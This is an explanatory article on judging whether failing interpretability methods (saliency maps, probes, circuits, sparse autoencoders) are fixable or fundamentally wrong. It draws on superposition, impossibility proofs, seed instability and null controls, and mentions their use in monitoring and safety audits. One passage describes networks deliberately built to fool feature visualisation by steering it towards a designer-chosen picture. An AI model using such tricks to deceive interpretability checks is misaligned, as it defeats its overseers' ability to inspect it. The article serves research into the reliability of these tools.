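# How to judge whether a failing interpretability method can be fixed or should be dropped

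## The methods and the two explanations of failure

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but the procedure sets the network's weights, often billions of numbers, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers have built tools that convert a network's internal numbers into something a person can read, such as a picture or a wiring diagram. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists practical aims for this work, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how they will act in new situations.

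Interpretability methods often disappoint, and there are two broad explanations when one does. The method may need more data, a larger size or better training, or the idea behind it may be mistaken, so that no refinement will make it work. The first explanation is a reason to keep improving the method and the second is a reason to drop it, but a single bad result usually fits both.

### Activations, features and superposition

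A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for an image or for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In many layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the main activation at each layer has 2,304 numbers.

A feature is a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent, such as a text being in French or an image containing a dog. The field has not agreed on a more precise definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first counts every function of the input as a feature, which is too loose because "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which is too strict because a network might use a chemical property that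 no chemist has described. The third, which the paper adopts, counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular.

Most current methods assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction wᵢ, the activation is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

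The best-known evidence comes from the lists of numbers that language software assigns to words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

Some neurons respond to roughly one feature, such as those in image networks that respond to curves, but many respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network harder to read. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions. For example, suppose a layer consists of a single number, which one feature pushes up and another pushes down. If both features are rare, they almost never occur together, so a positive value nearly always means the first and a negative value the second. A rule that cuts off values below zero can then recover each feature almost perfectly. Shi,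 Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a purely linear rule would lose at least half the variance of each feature.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks. When a network had to store five features in two dimensions and all of them were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, features stored this way interfere with each other, because each active feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours.

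It is less certain how far this carries over to full-sized networks, as Elhage and colleagues said. Finding neurons with several meanings doesn't settle the question, because Shi and colleagues note that perfectly perpendicular features also make neurons appear this way if the features' directions are rotated away from the neurons.

### Five methods

A saliency map starts from one image and one of the network's possible answers, and marks the pixels that mattered for that answer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the simplest recipe. Let S(I) be the network's score for "dog" on an image I. For one particular image I₀, compute the gradient

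w = ∂S/∂I at I = I₀

and draw the size of each entry as brightness. A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. The reasoning runs by analogy with a linear model, in which the weight on a pixel simply is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to I₀ a linear approximation holds, and the gradient supplies its weights. The authors hoped that the bright pixels would show where the object was. Later variants change the recipe. Grad-CAM, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes, uses gradients at a late layer of the network and gives a coarser heatmap with less noise.

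Feature visualisation keeps the network fixed and changes the image. Starting from random noise or a blank picture, an optimiser adjusts the pixels until one chosen unit responds strongly. The idea goes back to Erhan and colleagues in 2009. For an output class, Simonyan and colleagues searched for the image that maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the class score and the second term keeps the pixel values small. A photograph that excites a unit contains many things at once, whereas a synthetic image should contain mainly what the unit responds to. On its own, the procedure yields high-frequency noise, and much later work has tried to suppress it by blurring, by small random shifts, or by training a second model on natural images to keep the results realistic. Olah and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, concluded that poor pictures often came from optimisation problems with standard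 solutions, an early claim that a failure was fixable. *Feature Visualization* also shows a neuron that responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. A better optimiser would not change this result, because the picture was informative and gave evidence against the assumption that one neuron stands for one concept.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. It needs examples with labels, say sentences marked as past or present tense. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

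p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w and b are the numbers to be learned, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The first studies of this kind appeared in 2015. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99 per cent of test images, and the error fell almost steadily with depth to 31 per cent at the last block they measured. A high score shows that the property is readable. Whether the network uses it is another matter, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses, because the probe is trained separately and plays no part in producing the network's answers.

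Circuit research studies the computation itself. A circuit is a small part of a network that the researcher thinks carries out a particular behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) founded the programme on three claims: networks contain meaningful features, the weights connect these into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits recur across models. The researcher picks a behaviour, draws a diagram of the parts and connections that produce it, then tests the diagram by removing or altering a part and checking that the behaviour changes as predicted. An early success was the analysis of a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Sharkey and colleagues recount that the network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. In diagrams of large language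 models, the parts are now often units learned by a second model. Shi and colleagues describe how such diagrams include "error nodes" for whatever those units fail to capture.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the most popular source of such units and a direct response to superposition. If an activation is a sum of a few features out of a very large stock, then one might recover the stock by looking for a dictionary of directions that rebuilds every activation from a few entries. An SAE takes an activation x and computes

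z = ReLU(Ax + a)
x̂ = Dz + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, and each column of D is that latent's direction. A, a, D and d are learned by minimising, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the rewriting misses. The second adds up the strengths of the active latents, which favours solutions with few active latents. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some later designs drop the second term and cap the number of active latents instead.

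This formula does not mention concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) states the premise that links the two: if a dictionary does well on both terms, its directions should match the network's own features. Careful writers therefore call the dictionary's entries latents, and keep "feature" for the thing in the network that a latent may or may not match. The advantage of an SAE over a probe is that nobody has to name a concept in advance. SAEs for language models became popular in 2023, and within a year Anthropic had trained one with about 34 million latents on its Claude 3 Sonnet model. Training SAEs can take a lot of compute. Shi and colleagues report that a public set of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

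### What a poor score can mean

Suppose a team trains an SAE on a chat model and looks for a latent that is active when a user's request has harmful intent. The best latent separates harmful from harmless requests clearly less well than a linear probe does. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a result of this kind in 2025. The score depends on the goal, the premise about the network, the training objective, the optimiser and scale, and the measure of success, so a fault in any one of them could produce the same result.

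The goal may be at fault, because "harmful intent" may be a judgement that people make, with no compact counterpart in the network. Sharkey and colleagues raise this possibility for missing concepts in general: the sparse autoencoder (SAE) works as intended, but the network represents the matter in other terms. If so, the mistake was using an unsupervised method to look for a concept that people had already defined and could have labelled. However, a linear probe found a direction for harmful intent that also worked on new kinds of request, which is some evidence against this explanation.

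Shi and colleagues list five assumptions about the network that underlie SAEs: features are linear directions, each is one-dimensional, few are active at once, each can be found within a single layer, and the activations determine a single correct dictionary. If harmful intent were spread thinly over a dense pattern of activity, a few latents could not capture it. Some findings suggest that networks violate these assumptions. For example, Engels and colleagues found that some language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane, which a dictionary of single directions can cover only piece by piece. But several correlated one-dimensional features squeezed together could produce the same circle, so this example is open to dispute.

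**The training objective.** Even if the premise is true, the objective could still favor the wrong dictionary. Shi and colleagues present a small construction by Chanin and colleagues that shows how. To apply it here, let one direction, w₁, stand for "harmful request" and a perpendicular direction, w₂, stand for "asks for malware", which occurs only in harmful requests. An ordinary harmful request then has activation w₁, and a malware request has w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with entries w₁ and w₂ reconstructs both activations perfectly, and so does one with entries w₁ and w₁ + w₂. On a malware request, the first dictionary activates both latents, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while the second activates only its w₁ + w₂ latent, for a penalty of λ. The objective therefore favors the second dictionary, whose "harmful request" latent stays at zero on malware requests. Researchers call this absorption.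 The construction does not prove that every trained SAE ends up this way, but Chanin and colleagues did find a case in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for words beginning with S stayed inactive on "short". A "harmful intent" latent with the same defect would miss whole classes of harmful request and score poorly.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have a sound objective but fail because its training was inadequate. Its dictionary may be too small to hold every concept, many of its latents may have become stuck at zero, or its training text may be too narrow. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues, which found that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on text in chat format had one.

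A method's score can be misleading because of the test data, the way latents are selected, or the metric itself. The DeepMind researchers noticed that one of the latents that best separated their harmful from their harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, which worked only because the harmless set alone contained questions. SAEs had also scored badly in a benchmark on steering, where researchers alter activations to change a model's output. Shi and colleagues report that when Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels on the latents with supervised selection, the SAEs came close to a fine-tuned reference method, though still below plain prompting. Part of the low score was therefore due to how the latents had been selected. Scores can also be too high. Korznikov and colleagues found that several standard metrics barely fall when parts of the SAE are fixed at random values.

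Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind considered similar explanations for their own result. They thought missing or badly learned directions would mean that the field was not yet good enough at training SAEs. If harmful intent could not be built from a few of the network's concepts even with a perfect dictionary, that would suggest a fundamental problem with the method. They guessed that several causes were at work together.

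### Fixable failure and wrong approach

A failure is fixable if a better version of the same approach would remove it. An approach is wrong if no version of it would reach the stated goal, either because a premise is false or because the data do not determine the answer.

Both definitions depend on what counts as the same approach. For SAEs, the approach can reasonably be defined as rewriting activations as sparse sums of learned directions without using labels. Widening the dictionary, changing the training text or using a new sparsity penalty keeps the same approach, while switching to a labelled probe replaces it. This boundary is partly a convention, and a defender can abuse it by counting every change as a new version of the same approach, so that no result could ever show the approach to be wrong. Researchers therefore need to set the boundary before the results come in.

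Once the core of a method is defined, faults in the optimiser, the data or the scale are fixable almost by definition, provided the repair is practical. If a premise is false, the approach is wrong for any goal that depends on that premise. A fault in the training objective may or may not be fixable. Absorption, for example, is fixable if another objective within the core avoids it, but not if every objective that works without labels leads to absorption or something equally bad. If the measure is faulty, the test has not yet shown that the method fails.

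The clause about data covers cases in which several answers fit equally well. For example, if the strengths of two features, plotted against each other, form a perfectly round cloud of points, any pair of perpendicular axes describes the cloud equally well. More data will sharpen the cloud's outline but won't make any pair fit better than the others, so a method that uses only the cloud cannot identify which axes the network uses.

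A method should be judged against its stated goal, because it can be wrong for one purpose and good for another. Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. Their network was trained on image labels without marked positions, yet its error of 46.4 per cent beat the 50.0 per cent of their fully supervised entry from the year before. The winner's error was 29.9 per cent. A saliency map can locate a dog this way and still explain poorly why the network answered "dog". Likewise, a probe can be excellent at detecting harmful requests but give only weak evidence about how the network handles them. Smith and colleagues draw the same distinction for SAEs. One goal is to find the network's true concepts, if such things exist, and they judged current SAEs to be far from it. Another is to help with practical work, where an approximation may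 be enough, and they kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and puzzling behaviour.

Even with the goal fixed, the same researchers found it "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". The harmful-intent score shows why. An immature version of a good method would probably do worse than a well-tuned probe, and so would a method built on a false premise. Since both explanations predicted the result, observing it should hardly change anyone's opinion about which is right. What counts is the ratio

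P(result | the failure is fixable) / P(result | the approach is wrong)

A ratio near 1 means that the result, however disappointing, does not help decide between the two explanations. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence for one explanation over the other.

Kissane and colleagues' work on refusal comes closer to a test that distinguishes the two explanations. If the SAE lacked a refusal latent because its training text was too narrow, an SAE trained on chats should learn one. Training on chats should not help if the network has no sparse representation of refusal. The SAE trained on chats did learn the latent, which favours the fixable explanation for refusal but doesn't show whether the same holds for other concepts.

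A failure is stronger evidence against a method's premise when another possible cause has already been ruled out. Alain and Bengio observed that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. If a linear probe fails despite ample data and clean labels, bad optimisation is therefore unlikely to be the cause, and the failure counts more heavily against the premise that the property lies along a direction in that layer. SAE training has no such guarantee, so the same failure from an SAE is weaker evidence against the premise.

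## Proofs of limits and repeated runs

Because probe training is convex, a failed probe can't be blamed on a bad optimiser. A mathematical proof can rule out more. If it shows that a method must give the same explanation for two networks that behave differently, no amount of data, compute or tuning will help a reader tell them apart from that explanation. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, and the round cloud of points was an example. Every such proof has assumptions, and a method can still work if one of them fails or if the user's goal is more modest than the one the theorem addresses. Without a proof, researchers can get weaker evidence by repeating the method with a different random seed, size or test procedure and checking whether the answer changes.

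### One attribution, many models

Saliency maps are one kind of attribution method. Attribution methods give every input variable, such as a pixel or a loan applicant's income, a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used, both compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image or the training data as a whole. SHAP averages the effect of a variable over many combinations of the others, while Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

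Both methods satisfy two conditions that their users often cite in their favour. Completeness means that the attributions φⱼ add up to the difference between the model's output on the input x and its average output on the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ + … = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, each variable gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

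For example, suppose a model f takes one input, an applicant's income on a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs the probability of approving a loan. The applicant's income is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. Because there is only one input, completeness fixes its attribution at f(0.5) − f(0). Here are three possible models.

| Model | Rule | Attribution at 0.5 | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|
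| A | f(x) = x | 0.5 | raises the probability |
| B | f(x) = 3x up to 0.25, then 1 − x | 0.5 | lowers the probability |
| C | f(x) = 0.5 − x up to 0.25, then x | 0 | raises the probability |

Models A and B receive the same attribution, so an applicant who knows only the attribution cannot tell whether earning more would help. Models A and C are identical for every income above 0.25, but their attributions differ because completeness makes each attribution depend on the model's output at the distant baseline.

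Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this happens in general. For any behaviour near x and any attribution value, some model has both. A user might apply a rule to the attribution to decide whether more income helps or hurts. The rule has some probability of being right when more income helps, and some probability of being right when it hurts. In the worst case over models, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

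The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the variable must be able to vary continuously around x, and part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to match any chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood and to be piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and the attributions recover a linear model's behaviour exactly.

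Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think these failures extend beyond worst cases. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that variable at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two related local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance.

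Gradients do better here because they depend only on the model near x. In the example above they are 1, −1 and 1, all correct, though a gradient can be misleading about larger changes. Another option is to query the model directly instead of using attributions. With about 20,000 evaluations, a test for whether ten watermark pixels affect the output has over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than a known rate. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

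Complete and linear attribution is therefore the wrong approach for predicting the effect of a change to the input. Computing SHAP values more precisely would not help, because even exact values are uninformative for this purpose. The theorem does not apply to the goal of dividing a score among the variables relative to a baseline, which is what completeness was meant for.

### Guided backpropagation and feature visualisation

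Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient saliency map that produces much sharper pictures. At each ReLU on the backward pass, it drops negative signals and any signal from inactive neurons. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explained why the results look so good by analysing an untrained network with random weights.

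Let wᵢ be the filter of neuron i, and vᵢ the weight that connects it to the chosen answer. The plain gradient is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the active neurons. The random vᵢ are negative as often as positive, so the terms largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the terms with positive vᵢ. The active neurons are those with wᵢ·x > 0, whose filters point partly towards the image x, so their average lies along x. Adding these filters with positive weights therefore gives a copy of the image, whichever answer is chosen. In a convolutional network, each filter covers a small patch, so the copy appears patch by patch as a crisp drawing of the object.

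The proof requires many filters and random weights, but Nie and colleagues also found in experiments on trained networks that the pictures hardly depended on the class. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) gives a related argument for deep networks. Several methods replace the gradient with a backward rule that multiplies by matrices without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices usually sends every starting vector in nearly the same direction. For example, suppose the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the starting vectors are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "cat". The cosine of the angle between the two results is 0.8 after one multiplication and 0.997 after three. By the time the signal reaches the pixels, the results for different classes are nearly the same.

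Sixt and colleagues tested a range of these methods and found that all except DeepLIFT gave explanations that were independent of the later layers' parameters. The fault therefore lies in particular backward rules, and a different rule can avoid it. Plain gradients also avoid it. Randomisation tests of saliency maps, described in the next section, detect the same fault without any theory.

Feature visualisation finds the input on which a unit responds most strongly, and users then infer how the unit responds to everything else. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved that the location of a function's peak does not determine its values elsewhere, unless one already knows that the function belongs to a very restricted class, such as linear functions. The other values can change without moving the peak, as long as they stay below it. A better optimiser would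 not help, because even the image that produces the strongest response does not determine how the unit responds to other images.

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks that exploit the gap. Extra units distinguish photographs from the synthetic images that appear during optimisation. The network behaves as before on photographs, but on synthetic images another unit takes over and steers the optimiser towards a picture the designers chose. These networks were built deliberately, so on their own they are little evidence about ordinary ones. But the researchers also found that an ordinary image network processes synthetic images and photographs of the same class along largely different paths through most layers. The method can still serve a weaker goal, which is to suggest hypotheses to check on photographs, and human studies can test whether it helps people predict a unit's responses.

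### Circuits: cost, uniqueness and the choice of ablation

A circuit may exist and still take too long to find. A network with 60 neurons has more than 10¹⁸ subsets of neurons, too many to try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that, for plain layered networks and many definitions of a circuit, no algorithm can always find a circuit quickly, under the standard assumptions of complexity theory. They used reductions, which show that a fast circuit finder could be used to solve other problems that computer scientists have good reason to think are hard. Many of the circuit-finding problems stay hard even when the circuit is small or an approximate answer would be enough. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had already reached a similar result on approximation in *Resource demands of an implementationist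 approach to cognition*.

These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Researchers can also settle for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, even if other neurons in it are unnecessary. To find one, they can list the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one at a time. The full network shows the behaviour and the empty one does not, so some single removal breaks it, and a binary search finds such a point quickly. The hardness results are therefore a reason to doubt that any search can guarantee the smallest circuit in large networks, but they are not evidence that small circuits don't exist.

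A separate problem is that more than one explanation can fit the same network. For example, a network that computes "exactly one of A and B is true" might check for "A or B" and exclude "both A and B", or it might look for "A without B" and "B without A" separately. The two algorithms agree on every input, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish them, and researchers hope that the network's internals will. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they found several circuits with zero error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

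This result assumes the field's usual criteria, which count an explanation as valid if it reproduces the behaviour and responds correctly to interventions. Stricter criteria could reduce the number of valid explanations. Alternatively, researchers can stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation support correct predictions or successful changes to the network.

Two circuits sometimes differ because the tests measured different things. Researchers usually score a circuit by ablating (overwriting) all activations outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. They may replace those activations with zeros, the average activation over a set of prompts, or an activation from another prompt (resampling). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier works and found that no two used the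 same procedure.

Miller and colleagues mainly tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. In each prompt, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model should complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The score is the circuit's preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's preference. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87 per cent. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole components, the score rose substantially, and in the variant closest to the original hypothesis the median was well over 100 per cent. Ablating at every word position lowered the score. The order of averaging and dividing also affected it.

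They then turned to tiny networks compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. One network, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x, uses a connection that carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing this information with zeros destroys it, so the connection belongs to the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on such networks, but all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the answer key used the same kind of ablation as the search, so the fault was in the measure. Researchers can fix the measure by deciding what the task they want to explain includes, for instance whether working out positions is part of it.

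### A proof that blames the encoder

The theorems so far mostly count against a method's central claim. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) instead proves a limit on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that suggests a repair. An SAE learns a dictionary, and its encoder works out in a single step which few entries make up each activation. Sparse coding, an older and slower technique, solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's answer and the best available one.

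The theorem assumes that activations are sums of a few entries from a dictionary with more entries than the activations have dimensions. It also assumes that at least two entries can be active together, and that the activations contain enough information for an ideal solver to recover the entries. Under these conditions, a one-step encoder must get some activations wrong.

The proof can be illustrated with three features stored in two dimensions and an encoder without constant terms. Before the ReLU, the encoder computes three numbers. When feature 1 is active alone with strength 1, they must be (1, r, s), where r and s are zero or negative so that the ReLU removes them. When feature 2 is active alone with strength 1, they must be (t, 1, u), where t and u are also zero or negative. This step is linear, so activating both features gives the sum, (1 + t, 1 + r, s + u). The first two entries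 should both be 1, so t and r must be zero. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that all the unwanted entries are zero. The three features then produce (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which span three dimensions, but the outputs of a linear map from a two-dimensional space can span at most two.

This worst-case result rules out perfect recovery of every sparse combination, but an encoder may still be nearly right on most of the combinations that occur in practice. How far it falls short has to be measured. O'Neill and colleagues did this on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the active entries, sparse coding matched the true strengths over 10 per cent better than the SAE. An encoder with an extra hidden layer improved the dictionary by a similar margin.

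Results on a real network were mixed. The researchers trained an ordinary SAE, an encoder with a hidden layer, and sparse coding on GPT-2 activations, then had a language model write and test explanations of 500 latents from each. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and around 0.6 for the other two. The researchers suspect that they trained the sparse coding version poorly, and they have no firm explanation for why the encoder with a hidden layer scored higher.

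*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as a fast approximation to sparse coding, and the gap between the two vanishes if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. This failure is fixable because the encoder can be replaced while keeping the core of the approach. However, the proof assumes that activations are sparse combinations of dictionary elements, so it provides no evidence that real activations have this form.

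### Training the same autoencoder twice

If a network has one correct list of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training two SAEs, each with about 33,000 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

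Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For a larger SAE on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of one SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Unmatched latents tended to have poorer explanations, but many made good sense, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

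Inadequate training explains part of the disagreement, since longer training increased the overlap. Small dictionary size is a less likely cause, because Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs agreed less. If each SAE were too small and learned a different sample from one long list of features, larger SAEs should agree more. Design also affected the overlap, which was higher for SAEs with the older sparsity penalty than for those that cap the number of active latents.

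In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the dictionary instead of the seed. They asked whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of atomic features, meaning features that don't break down into simpler ones. Their SAEs for GPT-2 ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. When they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some reduced the reconstruction error, which showed that the smaller dictionary had missed something. For instance, the 1,536-latent SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the 768-latent SAE.

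A larger dictionary may not solve this problem, because other latents in the larger SAEs only recombined features that the smaller ones already had. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active at a time. The sparsity objective therefore favours the nine when the dictionary has room for them, much as it favours absorption.

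To see whether real latents were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and a few others, including words that start with a capital E. Given explanations of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Still, small dictionaries miss features and large ones fuse them, so choosing the right size alone is unlikely to produce a canonical list. The researchers left open whether such a list exists.

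### Wrong premise or several valid descriptions

Runs may disagree for at least three reasons. Training may be stuck or unfinished, the network may have a definite structure that several descriptions capture equally well, or the method may impose a structure on activations that don't have it. Only the third makes the method's premise false, but the second is enough to rule out a goal that requires a unique answer.

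The best evidence for the second source comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds and matched latents by decoder direction alone, a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose used. About half the latents reappeared in nearly every run, while roughly a tenth reappeared in almost none. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens, so more training was not going to remove it.

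Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across runs, but the space they jointly spanned did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. In the plane, they found different directions each time, and a given latent reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. As with the round cloud of points, the choice of axes within a real plane is arbitrary. The researchers do not say that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way. The spaces in GPT-2 are also large, with an effective dimension of around 60 per cent of the whole, so we should expect some agreement between them.

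Removing some of the stable latents harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that solve physics equations. SAEs trained with different seeds had an average dictionary similarity of only about 0.35, but the degree to which causal effects were concentrated in a few latents stayed stable when the networks were retrained. Such a result is safer to use for judging how localised a computation is than for naming each latent.

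Agreement between runs does not prove that a dictionary is right. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty had under 1 per cent unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less well. An objective that rewards absorption or "blue square" latents could produce the same mistaken dictionary every time. Stability is therefore a necessary but weak condition for claiming to have found the network's own features.

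Instability can also come from the network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof about rankings of input variables that carry overlapping information. Two equally accurate models may rely on different members of a pair of such variables. No fixed ranking can then be faithful to both models, so a faithful ranking must change when someone retrains the model. A method can avoid this problem by allowing ties or by describing a group of models instead of one. This does not explain the instability of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, which all described the same network.

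A good way to tell whether two different descriptions of a circuit really conflict is to swap one for the other and see whether anything changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did this for Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the statistics of the prompts changed but the task stayed the same, the search found circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own circuits were not interchangeable. That is more serious for anyone submitting a circuit as evidence in a safety audit, because two defensible analyses would then support different claims about the same model.

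The number of alternative circuits may depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one experiment, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the count of alternatives also depends on the ablation method.

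Whether several valid descriptions amount to a failure depends on what the user wanted. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope that SAEs could list all of a model's features and so help establish that it "will never lie". A list that changes with the seed cannot support that claim, because the auditor's run may have missed a latent that matters. Someone who wants to detect or alter one behaviour needs only a single dictionary with a useful direction, and can check that direction on new data. For this purpose, Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever works best.

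## Controls in which there is nothing to find

A method that gives the same answer on every run may still be measuring the wrong thing. For example, a saliency map that always traces the outline of a dog could depend only on the photograph and not on the network. Repeating the method would not reveal this, but a null control can. In a null control, the researcher applies the method to material that lacks whatever the method is meant to find. A network with random weights has learned nothing about dogs. If its saliency map for "dog" looks just like the trained network's map, the map is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

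How strongly a success supports a method's claim depends on how often the method also succeeds on the control. Suppose people find a method's explanations convincing for 90 per cent of the units in a trained network and 85 per cent of the units in a random one. A convincing explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so it hardly supports the claim that the unit has learned something. If people found only 5 per cent of the explanations for the random network convincing, the ratio would be 18.

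This reasoning assumes that the control lacks what the method is meant to find, and that the score can reflect the difference. Most disputes over null controls in interpretability are about whether these assumptions hold.

### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two null controls on popular saliency methods. In the first, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks until no trained weights remained. After each step they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained small networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, because it has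 learned no real relationship between images and labels. If a map of a medical scan looked the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

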